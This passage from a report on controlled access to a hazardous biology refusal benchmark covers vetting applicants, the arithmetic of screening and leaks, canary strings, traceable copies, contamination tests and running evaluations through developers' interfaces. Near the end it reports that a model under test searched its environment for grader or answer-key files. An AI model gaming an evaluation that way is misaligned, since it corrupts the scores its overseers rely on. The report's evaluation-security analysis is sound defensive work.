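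The applicant's security plan must be specific enough to judge without taking a month to write. The International Cancer Genome Consortium, which shares tumour data among researchers in many countries, at first asked applicants for an extensive assessment of their computer security. It later let them certify that they followed good practice, but kept the right to audit them (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012, *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*). Certification alone is too weak for hazardous prompts, so the committee asks where the file will be, who will open it and which machines will run the models. The group lends her a prepared laptop.

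The director and the committee members declare their interests. The director discloses a grant from a company that built one of the five models. The committee does not refuse her access over the grant, but it requires her to name it in any publication and bars the company from seeing the prompts. A committee member who used to employ her withdraws from the vote.

The others approve six months of access for the director and one named colleague. Before the file leaves the country, the group asks its export lawyer whether the transfer needs a licence.

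A committee that refuses an application owes the applicant an explanation. To be useful, the explanation should include the condition the applicant failed to meet and what would satisfy it. The NIH committees that control access to genomic data comment on every rejection, and the investigator can correct the request and resubmit it. The most common reasons for rejection are an unsuitable ethics approval letter, a research plan that does not match the limits on the data, and errors in the list of personnel.

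A refusal based on suspected deception is harder to explain, because telling an impostor which detail gave them away would help with the next attempt. The committee can say that it could not confirm the applicant's identity and keep the full reason in a protected record. An honest applicant will find this answer frustrating, so an appeal has to go to someone who can read that record. The outside panel could hear the appeal within 30 days and let the applicant submit new evidence.

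### Applicants without a well-known institution

The director's application succeeded partly because the committee was willing to look beyond a famous name. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A professor at a large university has publications, a staff web page and an office that routinely signs agreements. A capable researcher at a new non-profit may have none of these, and an independent researcher has no employer to sign anything. In genomics, the lack of an institutional signature can rule people out altogether. According to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, researchers can use the All of Us platform only if their institution has signed an agreement with the programme.

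An affiliation provides some accountability, because an employer can discipline its staff and colleagues may notice odd behaviour. But it is weak evidence of what a person intends, since a respected laboratory can employ someone malicious. The committee should treat affiliation as one way to show accountability and accept others.

Carter and Butchello mention sponsorship as one possibility, where an organisation that the committee already trusts vouches for the applicant. For a benchmark, the sponsor could also sign the agreement and accept responsibility for a breach. But people who lack a well-known employer often lack well-known contacts too. The group could reduce this problem by recruiting a few willing sponsors in different regions and introducing applicants to them. Someone who still cannot find a sponsor could read the prompts in a supervised room or ask the group to run the test.

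Repeated checks are a particular burden on small organisations. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* proposes a standard credential that different archives can use to confirm a researcher's identity and role. If several benchmark stewards recognised the same credential, the director of a small organisation would have to prove her identity only once. Each committee would still judge her project, and the committees would need a quick way to tell one another that a credential had been withdrawn.

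Bans on applicants from particular countries exclude more people than the risk justifies. They shut out every honest researcher at an institution in a listed country, while someone with bad intentions can apply from elsewhere. A steward must follow any bans that legally bind it. Where no legal ban applies, the committee can assess the applicant's institution and any ties it has to weapons programmes.

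Identifying themselves can also put honest applicants at risk. One of NTI's interviewees said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. If the group publishes the names of approved users, as NIH does, it could list only the organisation for individuals at such risk.

The group should also publish approval rates and waiting times each year by region and type of institution, because the measures above don't show whether the committee is treating people fairly. If universities wait two weeks and small non-profits wait ten, the difference will be hard to dismiss.

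### The Paraphrase Project and IBBIS

The Paraphrase Project, a study by Microsoft researchers and outside partners, had a separate organisation handle applications for access. The study found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that some DNA-order screening software missed. The team worked confidentially with DNA companies and others to improve the software, and waited for the improvements to be adopted before publishing in *Science* in October 2025.

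It then had to decide what to do with the data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes consultations with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which handles requests as follows:

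1. The requester gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether the requester is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. The requester signs an agreement tailored to the request, which includes a promise of non-disclosure.
4. IBBIS releases the material.

The scheme sorts material into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. It has a procedure for declassifying material when the risk falls. It also provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run it, a problem that few benchmark stewards seem to have planned for.

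*Science* made the arrangement possible by agreeing to publish the paper without the full data. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Most journals and many funders require open data, and several people interviewed for NTI's case studies had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. A researcher who risks losing a publication by restricting a file has a strong reason to call it harmless. The journal's agreement removed that pressure. IBBIS decides on individual requests.

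Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment, modelled on the one that funds Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, to pay for storage and review indefinitely. Committees often rely on members' goodwill, and in the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 71% of members said the work was not in their job description. An endowment also protects the committee's independence better than an annual grant, because the donor cannot threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome decision.

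Few research groups could afford to do the same. A small, unnamed organisation in NTI's case studies had very similar materials and expected to spend staff time on every user and perhaps pay lawyers to draft agreements and check export rules. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, adds that most such committees now count open-source software as a contribution but would not count a managed release in the same way. A young researcher would therefore get little credit for the extra work. A shared host serving many benchmarks could spread the cost, and a private non-profit with no review committee of its own would benefit most.

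Microsoft presents the scheme as a model for other fields. The design is good, but Microsoft's account gives no figures for requests received or granted, the time they took, or the size of the endowment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of requests IBBIS approves. Annual totals of requests and approvals would show this without revealing anything hazardous.

### What genomic committees approve

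Genomic committees have published more figures. One NIH committee, which controlled data from six studies of genes and common diseases, approved 749 (79%) of the 945 requests it received between 2007 and 2011. The cancer consortium's access office had approved all 19 projects that applied by June 2012, covering 123 users, although it sent back some inaccurate or unclear applications.

A record of no refusals could mean that every applicant was honest and qualified, or that the review would have missed any who weren't. The common grounds for rejection at NIH suggest that these committees mostly catch mismatched plans and faulty paperwork, problems that a careful liar can avoid.

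Detected breaches are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations against 42,292 approved requests for genomic data up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. They include software errors, mistakes by the people who submitted data, and results published before an embargo ended. The low rate is encouraging about ordinary researchers' conduct, but it excludes violations that nobody noticed or reported. Genomic data probably attracts fewer people who want to cause mass harm than a list of dangerous biology questions would.

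Committees can disagree about the same request. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues describe inconsistent decisions between committees as a growing concern. In the 2022 survey, 29% of members blamed delays on differing interpretations within their own committee. Neither study measured how often two committees reach opposite decisions. A steward could run a small test of this by giving ten old applications, with names removed, to two groups of reviewers who work separately.

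Software that matches standard data-use codes may make access decisions more consistent. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues report a trial in which one such program agreed with human committees on all 51 requests. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good committee will refuse more honest applicants than dangerous ones if dangerous applicants are rare. Suppose 200 people apply and 2 of them mean harm. If the committee refuses 80% of dangerous applicants and 5% of honest ones, it will refuse, on average, about 10 honest applicants and fewer than 2 dangerous ones.

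- Of the 2 harmful applicants, the committee refuses 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 on average and approves 0.4.
- Of the 198 legitimate applicants, it refuses 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 and approves 188.1.

For every 200 applicants, the review refuses about 10 legitimate ones and an average of 1.6 harmful ones, so only about one refusal in seven stops someone dangerous. The committee should therefore not treat a refusal as evidence of bad intent, or share the names of refused applicants as suspects. The review is still very useful, because it reduces the harmful share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 470 approved users. It approves an average of 0.4 harmful people per 200 applicants, so over five rounds of 200 it would probably let in about two.

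The result depends heavily on the three assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Harmful applicants refused | Harmful applicants approved | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 20 of the 200 mean harm | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Review catches only 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Review wrongly refuses only 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

Nobody knows the real share of harmful applicants. The 80% detection rate is also optimistic for some of them, because identity checks work well against an impostor with a false affiliation but may do almost nothing against a qualified scientist with a real project and a hidden purpose. If a refused applicant can try again under another name, and each review independently has an 80% chance of catching them, their chance of getting in rises from 20% to 36% over two attempts.

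The figures leave out people who never apply because they expect to fail. If review deters most malicious people, it does more good than the table shows. It may also deter some honest researchers, who are not counted in the 9.9.

In the example, screening wrongly refuses about six applicants for each harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It seems justified for the 40 most restricted prompts, especially if the group offers to test the refused applicants' models. It does not seem justified for a prompt that would give a malicious reader only slight help, and such a prompt may belong at a more open level.

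Appeals can improve the balance between wrongful refusals and harmful approvals. If appeals granted access to seven in ten of the legitimate applicants who had been refused and one in ten of the harmful ones, wrongful refusals would fall from 9.9 to about 3, while harmful approvals would rise from 0.4 to 0.56. The group might accept that trade-off for the controlled prompts but require stronger evidence in appeals for access to the enclave.

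### Delay and emergencies

Legitimate applicants can lose months even when the committee approves them, although committees often report short reviews. The cancer consortium's office took an average of seven days over its last five new applications before June 2012. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 42% of members said their committee finished within a week, while 27% said it took at least four weeks. Dementias Platform UK, which provides access to dozens of long-running health studies, aims to respond within 28 days. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, which suggests that a few requests take far longer.

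Applicants wait longer than the review itself takes, because they also have to fill in the form, find a signatory and receive the data. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey of 80 researchers who had used NIH's dbGaP archive. Asked how long the whole process took the first time, only 37.5% said less than three months, and another 37.5% said three to four months. A steward checking whether its process is too slow should therefore measure from the day an applicant opens the form.

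Some of the delay is avoidable. *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* describes a European research consortium that let a small executive group approve straightforward requests immediately and refer harder ones to the full committee. The university group could do the same for renewals and for organisations it has already checked. It could promise a decision on all other requests within 28 days of a complete application. If the committee misses the deadline, the request should go to the chair of the outside panel, who must obtain a decision within a week. Approving overdue requests automatically would be dangerous, because a malicious applicant could get access by sending a complicated request at a busy time.

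For the same reason, the group should not give people temporary access while they wait. One researcher suggested temporary access in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, after complaining that a cancer data committee was taking two months when others took one to three days.

The argument about delay is strongest in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by the same academic who raised the promotion problem, considers how the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels might have affected research in early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome sequence openly on 10 January. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data on the virus to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposal, much of the research on how the virus entered cells might have been restricted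 at first. An expert panel could have lifted the restrictions, but it would have had to decide before anyone knew how large the outbreak would become, perhaps at its first meeting.

The post supports the proposal and argues only for a faster exception. Its historical account is hypothetical, since nobody knows how quickly such a panel would have acted. But the problem is real, because a committee that waits until an emergency to write its emergency rules will respond late.

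The argument applies less directly to a benchmark, since nobody needs a list of test prompts to design a vaccine. A more likely emergency is that a newly released model seems to give dangerous help, and a government testing body needs to know within days whether it does. The group can vet a few such bodies in advance, sign agreements with them and name the staff who may receive the prompts. In an emergency, any two committee members could approve sharing the prompts within 24 hours. The full committee would review the decision within a week, and access would end after 14 days unless the committee extended it.

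Emergency access should be open only to those the committee has already vetted. A competent impostor would claim to be writing from a health ministry and demand the prompts by that night. If an unvetted organisation has a real emergency, the group can run the tests itself that day and send back the scores.

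## Protecting the data after access is granted

The director of the Nairobi non-profit now has 60 of the university group's 110 controlled prompts on a laptop and permission to use them for six months. The prompts' security depends on what she and her colleague do, and the group can observe only part of it.

### What the steward can check

The table lists the main terms of an access agreement and shows, for each term, what a steward can check and what the steward has to take on trust.

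| Term | What the steward can verify | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Named users only | Who the users are, and which account opened the file | Nobody lends a login or shows a colleague the screen |
| Encrypted storage | The settings on a machine that the steward supplies | The settings on the user's own machine after the first inspection |
| Access logs | Activity on a system the steward controls | Logs that the user keeps and could edit |
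| No onward sharing | Copies that turn up in public | Private copies, and what people remember or repeat |
| No training on the items | Signs of training in a model's scores or outputs | Training that leaves no visible sign |
| Expiry and deletion | The account is closed and the laptop is back | No other copy exists |
| Breach reporting | Whether a report of a known breach came on time | Breaches that only the user knows about |
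| Suspension | The user can no longer log in | The user stops working with copies already made |

Protection depends most on where the file is kept. Because it lent the director a laptop, the group can encrypt the disk, turn off file sharing and read the log when the laptop comes back. If the group had emailed her the prompts, it could verify almost nothing afterward.

The group can enforce some terms automatically, such as by closing the account on the last day of the six-month access period. For terms that depend on trust, it needs penalties that also affect the user's employer, such as suspending the whole organisation or naming it in a public notice. It should penalise a hidden breach much more heavily than a reported one, because otherwise a user who loses a file has a good reason to hide the loss.

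UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, requires every institution on a project to attest each year that it is following the rules. Such written assurances are weaker than they look, because an institution can attest only to what it knows and is willing to report.

### Two exposures at UK Biobank

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data without names, addresses or health service numbers. The researchers signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete it when their project ended. In 2024, UK Biobank moved most work to an online platform and stopped nearly all downloads of participants' records, but many researchers still had the files they had already downloaded.

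Researchers accidentally made some of those files public. Journals encourage researchers to post their analysis code online, and during 2025 a growing number of researchers posted participants' data with it. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will.

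UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, daily automated scans and sanctions, and suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool before posting code on GitHub. It also requires them to register their accounts on code-sharing sites, so UK Biobank knows where to look.

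The other exposure was deliberate. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank's investigation (2026) found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, one of them covering all 500,000 people. In two cases, the hospital concerned admitted that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The sellers had apparently altered the data and exported it as if it were research results, which UK Biobank's research platform let researchers download without checking the contents.

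UK Biobank traced the listings using the code numbers that stand in for participants' names, because these show which project received a dataset. The method worked well for two listings. For the third, a screenshot showed numbers from one hospital's project, but the dataset behind the listing had gone to a different project at another hospital. UK Biobank has no clear explanation for this.

Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings within about a week, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to them. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but its account depends heavily on what the hospitals told it, and the platform's old activity logs may be incomplete.

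On 23 April, UK Biobank also closed the platform to everyone and notified 28,582 researchers. It first expected to reopen in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that an outside security firm had approved the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages. A few people's misconduct therefore left thousands of honest researchers without access for more than six months.

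About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their UK Biobank data after their contracts ended, despite reminders. The contract lets UK Biobank audit them, and it now plans to do so according to risk. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, also announced that when access reopens, only researchers and institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and deletion will get back in. An institution that has finished with the data for good has less reason to respond, so a benchmark steward should collect proof of deletion before releasing a final result or returning a deposit.

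Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue after approval, and that safeguards such as audit logs should be tied to institutions' responsibility for what happens to the data. The borrowed accounts support this argument, because vetting the registered researchers could not have stopped a colleague who had their password, but a check on outgoing files might have.

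Such checks also take far less staff time for a benchmark. Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. The university group might have a dozen files to read in a month. The group should also publish an address for anonymous reports, because UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings.

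### Canary strings

The canary string that lets developers filter a benchmark out of their training data is usually a long random code that appears nowhere else. It can also help detect a leak. After training, anyone can give a model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the missing half is 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are about 18 quintillion possibilities, so a correct completion means the model has almost certainly seen the string.

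A canary string is a unique code placed in test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A model that can complete the string has not necessarily seen the questions, since a web page may have quoted the string alone. Failure to complete it is even weaker evidence that the model has not seen them, because models do not memorise everything they read and the questions may have been copied without the string. Filtering also protects the data only if developers choose to do it and the filter works. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carried a canary string, but in 2023 OpenAI found that parts of the collection had entered GPT-4's training data.

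A published canary string also gives people who want hazardous files something to search for. The group should use separate strings for its open and controlled prompts. It can publish the open string and give the controlled one only to the staff who filter developers' training data.

### Copies that differ by recipient

A steward can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its recipient. Suppose that five of the 60 prompts can each appear in two wordings with the same meaning, such as "begin" or "start". The group records one wording as 0 and the other as 1, which gives each copy a five-digit code and allows 32 different copies. If the director's copy is 01101 and a file with that code appears on a forum, the group knows which copy leaked.

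Choosing between two wordings in each of five marked prompts gives only 32 codes, which is too few for 50 recipients. They would need at least six marked prompts, even with no allowance for error. If a leak includes only three of the five marked prompts, the pattern fits four different codes. If someone retypes a prompt and changes "begin" to "start", the altered code may match an innocent recipient's. To identify the source despite one such change, any two codes must differ in at least three places. At most four of the 32 codes can all differ from one another by that much, and 50 recipients would need ten marked prompts.

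Collusion is harder to deal with. Two recipients who compare their files can find every place where the files differ and choose either wording at each one. With copies coded 01101 and 00011, they could make eight versions, six of which would point to someone else.

More choices help with both problems. Suppose the group uses 40 and sets them at random for each of 50 recipients. An innocent recipient's copy will match a leaked file on about 20, while the real source's copy will match on nearly all. The chance that any of the 49 innocent copies matches on 35 or more is about one in 30,000. If two recipients mix their copies evenly, each of their copies will match the result on about 30. The chance that at least one innocent copy also matches on 30 or more is 5%, which is too high for an accusation. With 80 choices, the equivalent chance falls to about 0.02%.

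These marks disappear if someone paraphrases or translates the prompts, so the director's Swahili versions would carry none of them. Changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses, so the group should run both versions of each prompt on several models and drop any pair that produces different results. Even a perfect match shows only which copy got out. The recipient may have leaked it deliberately, lent someone a password or lost a laptop, and UK Biobank's unexplained screenshot is a reason not to assume the leak was deliberate.

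### Comparing scores on shared and unshared items

The group can also test for contamination with a held-out set, as Wu and colleagues did for their medical benchmark. The group picked the director's 60 prompts at random, so if it gives every approved user the same 60, the other 50 will be a held-out set of similar difficulty.

Suppose a new model refuses 54 of the 60 shared prompts (90%) and 35 of the 50 unshared ones (70%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. With sets this small, gaps under about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. The group should also check models that finished training before it shared any prompts. If those models show the same gap, the shared prompts are probably just easier to recognise as dangerous.

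At the usual 5% threshold, a group that tests 50 models should expect two or three to show a suspicious gap by chance. The comparison can miss a developer that trained on the leaked prompts and many variations of them, since that may raise refusals on the unshared prompts too. It detects only training, so it can't show whether a person has read a leaked prompt and misused it.

### How small risks add up

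The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, even if each one is very unlikely to leak a file. If 50 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39%.

| Arrangement | At least one leak in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recipients, 1% each | 39% | 78% |
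| 25 recipients, 1% each | 22% | 53% |
| One place, 1% | 1% | 3% |
| One place, 5% | 5% | 14% |

Halving the number of recipients nearly halves the risk in the first year, and so does halving the time each of them holds the file, provided they actually delete it. The director's six-month limit is therefore useful even if she is completely trustworthy.

Keeping the prompts in one place, such as a secure enclave, reduces the risk much more. It may be a more attractive target, and 50 people would still be using it, so a yearly risk of 1% could be too optimistic. But it would remain the safer choice at any yearly risk below 39%. A breach could be worse, though, because a thief could take all the controlled prompts, not only the 60 that recipients hold.

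The true leak rate for benchmarks is unknown. NIH detected violations in about 0.1% of approved requests, which suggests a lower rate than UK Biobank's experience does. More than 4,000 projects had downloaded UK Biobank's data, so if each of the 80 notices to GitHub concerned a different project, about 2% of the projects had a public leak within six months.

The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If several recipients use the same AI provider to run the prompts, a single fault there could expose all their copies. For a given average risk, shared causes like this raise the chance of a year without any leak, but also the chance that several copies leak at once.

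### When users dispute a suspension

A steward can use its power to cut off careless users against those it finds inconvenient. Disputes over this can become bitter, as happened with GISAID, a database through which laboratories around the world share virus sequences. Its users must identify themselves and may not pass the data on, a rule meant to protect contributing laboratories. During the COVID-19 pandemic, GISAID also gave some developers a regular feed of data for public tools that track new variants.

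On 14 December 2025, GISAID ended its agreement with the developer of CoV-Spectrum, one of these tools, with immediate effect. The agreement allowed the dashboard to display only aggregate data. In its letter, GISAID (2025) alleged that the dashboard had let anonymous visitors retrieve the details of more than 17 million sequences, and attached examples of complete records that it had rebuilt this way. It demanded that the developer and everyone with a copy delete the data. The developer had denied such a breach in November, writing, "At no moment has it been possible to download bulk sequencing data."

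Retrieving records through many separate queries may not count as a bulk download, but the agreement also prohibited any interface that would let people reconstruct the data. If GISAID's examples are accurate, they are good evidence that the dashboard broke that term.

GISAID's treatment of Nextstrain, which maps how viruses evolve, is harder to defend as enforcement. GISAID stopped updating Nextstrain's feed on 1 October 2025 because its resources were limited and few people downloaded Nextstrain's data packages. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, reply that those packages were a by-product and that the feed existed to keep Nextstrain's public website current. GISAID offered to run the analysis itself, but Bedford and Neher thought this unworkable because they continually change their methods and want to keep their analyses separate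 from other people's.

GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives a different account, in which the developer welcomed the offer but never followed it up. It also stresses that the people concerned lost only their special feeds and can still use the database like anyone else. It gives low demand as the reason for ending Nextstrain's feed, but presents the case alongside three others that involve alleged breaches. In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026), the Nextstrain team accuses GISAID of rewriting history.

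In either case, the public lost some of Nextstrain's geographical coverage. Nextstrain can still analyse sequences from open databases, but these have gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Think Global Health warns that a similar interruption early in the next pandemic would be devastating.

GISAID users can appeal decisions to its Compliance Board, which upheld one against the developer of another dashboard. However, members of the board had helped guide GISAID's audits, so a user who loses an appeal has some reason to doubt the board's impartiality. A contributor whose data had leaked might equally complain that GISAID acted too slowly.

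The university group can avoid much of this by separating urgent suspension from permanent removal. If it has evidence of a leak, one designated person can block the user's account the same day. Within two days, the group sends the user the evidence and the term it believes they broke. The user has two weeks to reply, and the outside panel, whose members took no part in the investigation, decides within 30 days whether to remove access permanently. If the group wants to end access because of cost or low use, it should say so, give perhaps 90 days' notice and let users finish the tests they have started.

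### What to do when a benchmark leaks

Four months into the director's project, someone tells the group that 12 of the 60 shared prompts are on a public forum. The group saves a dated copy of the page, asks the forum to remove it and stops all new downloads. The removal request should give the page's address without quoting the prompts. Staff looking for more copies should avoid pasting prompts into a search engine or chatbot, which would spread them further.

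The group then compares the leaked wording with its 50 recipients' copies. If it marked 40 wordings across the 60 prompts, the 12 prompts on the forum contain about eight of them. There is a 17% chance that at least one innocent recipient's copy matches all eight, so a match justifies questioning a recipient but not banning them.

The group retires all 60 shared prompts from scoring, because whoever posted 12 of them probably has the rest. Retired prompts keep their hazard labels and stay under controlled access. Since they no longer count toward scores, developers can train models to refuse them, and the group can offer them to safety teams under a separate agreement.

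The experts replace the leaked prompts with new ones on the same themes and at similar difficulty. They should not paraphrase the leaked prompts, because a model may have learned to recognise them. The new prompts go through the same labelling and panel review as the originals, which could take months, so it helps to have some approved prompts in reserve. The group must never share the 50 held-out prompts to fill the gap, because it would then have nothing left for detecting the next leak.

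Until replacements for the leaked prompts are ready, the group reports scores on the 50 unshared prompts and recalculates every earlier result on the same 50. If an older model had refused 48 of the 60 leaked prompts and 32 of the other 50, its score would fall from 73% overall to 64%, so comparing its old score with a newer model's score on the 50 would be misleading. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. When the new prompts arrive, the group also tests the older models that are still available on them, so that it can compare scores across the two versions of the test. It marks the scores of any model that may have trained on the leaked prompts, keeping in mind that they may have leaked long before anyone noticed.

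The group should tell the university and the outside panel about a leak within 24 hours. UK Biobank's full board learned of the Xianyu listings a week after the tip-off, and its investigators have since set a 24-hour limit for informing a committee of the board. The group should then tell its approved users and the developers whose models it tests, so that they can search their training data and block the leaked prompts. If a prompt could give someone substantial help with an attack, the group should also contact the relevant government agency.

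The public notice needs more care because it could send people looking for the forum post. The group can announce immediately that the current version of the benchmark is unreliable, then give the number of prompts affected and the likely date of the leak once the page is down. If the page stays up, the group should not withhold those details indefinitely. At UK Biobank, the participants who first heard about the sale from the news were especially upset, and a developer that learns from a journalist that its published score is unreliable will probably react the same way.

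## Testing a model without handing over the prompts

If an applicant needs only a model's score, the university group can run the test itself instead of handing out another copy of the prompts. How well this protects the 40 most restricted prompts depends on who runs the test and on whose computer.

The simplest case is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), so the group can run the model on its own machine and nobody else sees the prompts. Running a large model this way is expensive. Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters. Even in the 8-bit version, the weights take up about 501 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least seven 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs).

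A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls, and developers rarely share the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. One side therefore has to trust the other, or both have to trust something else. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, sorts the options by who has to be trusted. The table compares four arrangements by who can see what.

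| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts | Who holds the model | Who can see the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a supplied copy of the test | Steward and developer | Developer | Developer, and the steward if the developer shares them |
| The steward tests through the developer's interface | Steward and developer | Developer | Steward and developer |
| A trusted third party runs the test on its own machines | Steward and third party | Developer and third party | Third party, and anyone it sends them to |
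| The test runs in a hardware enclave | Steward | Developer | Whoever both sides agreed on |

### When the developer runs the test

Giving the developer a copy takes the steward the least work but protects the prompts least. In a recent example, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection ran the whole BioTIER refusal test on Beam and 12 other models. It tried each prompt three times, and a jury of three AI models decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal.

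Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts that models should refuse, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. The highest was 77.1%, and ten models refused 35.9% or less. Beam responded to 97.2% of the harmless prompts without refusing.

Reflection chose the graders and used the result to support its conclusion that releasing Beam would add little biological risk. All three jury models were also among the 13 under test, so each helped to grade its own responses. However, Reflection also published a less flattering result, Beam's score of 61% on a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. That was the highest score of the 13 models and well above the 31% that SecureBio gives as a benchmark for experts. Because Beam is open-weight, SecureBio can also download it and repeat the whole test with its own graders, which it could not do with a closed model.

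Running the copied prompts also produced a large store of hazardous material. The published rates imply that more than 8,000 attempts on the dangerous prompts did not end in a refusal. Some may have returned no text, but Reflection must protect or delete the answers from the rest. The scoring rules also cover responses blocked by a "model provider's safety system", so some prompts may have passed through other companies' servers. A steward who supplies a copy should ask where every comparison model will run and set a date for deleting the outputs.

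A test kept off the internet can still contaminate training data once a developer has it. Reflection also used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Irregular, a security testing company, and argues that Beam could not have memorised the solutions because the challenges were secret. Secrecy does make it unlikely that the solutions reached Beam's training data through a web crawl. But if a developer keeps the challenges and its models' attempts at them, they could end up in the training data of its next model.

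Models with tools also need monitoring during the test. In one of SecureBio's DNA design tasks, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but a developer that stored the answer key in the same environment would have exposed it to the model.

### Testing through the developer's interface

The steward can instead keep the file and send prompts one at a time through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model on the developer's servers. The steward then controls the grading and receives every response. This method is enough for most refusal and knowledge tests, which do not require access to the model's internals.

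SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, using BioTIER and several other benchmarks. OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. The newer version refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but the GPT-5.4 figure included refusals by those filters. SecureBio therefore could not say how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in public use. A steward should ask to test a model without its filters, to see what someone who got past them could obtain, and again with them on, to see what ordinary users will encounter.

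The developer also decides how long the test lasts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only days. Two had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Keeping prompts out of the developer's logs

The main weakness of testing through an interface is that each prompt reaches the developer's server as readable text. The server may save the prompt for billing, debugging or misuse monitoring. An engineer who later builds a training set from saved conversations may include it without knowing that it came from a test. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that prompts recorded during an online test can easily end up in training data this way.

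A contract can forbid storage and training, as the group's access agreements already require of hosted AI services. For the 40 most restricted prompts, the group's contract with a developer should also:

- extend both bans to the model's responses, to backups and to any cloud company that hosts the model;
- bar staff from reading the prompts and responses, except to fix a fault that the developer reports to the group;
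- require the developer to report any accidental copy within 24 hours and confirm in writing that it has deleted it.

The developer can also provide a separate access point with logging turned off. It may hesitate, because it uses logs to catch people seeking dangerous help, and a burst of hazardous prompts looks like such an attempt. The group should agree on the account and dates with the developer in advance, or the developer's monitoring may block the test partway through.

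The group can check the setting by sending 20 harmless prompts, each containing a unique code, and asking the developer to search its systems for the codes the next day. A match would prove that something still records prompts. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that nothing does, because the developer might not search everywhere or report honestly.

In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) list sending prompts to model vendors among the ways a benchmark can fail. They consider verifying with the developer's engineers that nobody will record the prompts, but would count this remedy as applied only if all the engineering staff confirmed it. Few stewards could get that confirmation from a large company. Trask and colleagues also warn that contracts and no-logging systems can fail even when everyone means to comply.

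The group should therefore treat any prompt it sends as exposed to the developer that receives it, and record the developer and the date. To limit contamination, it could send only 20 of the 40 prompts and save the others for the developer's next model, but a score from 20 prompts has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way.

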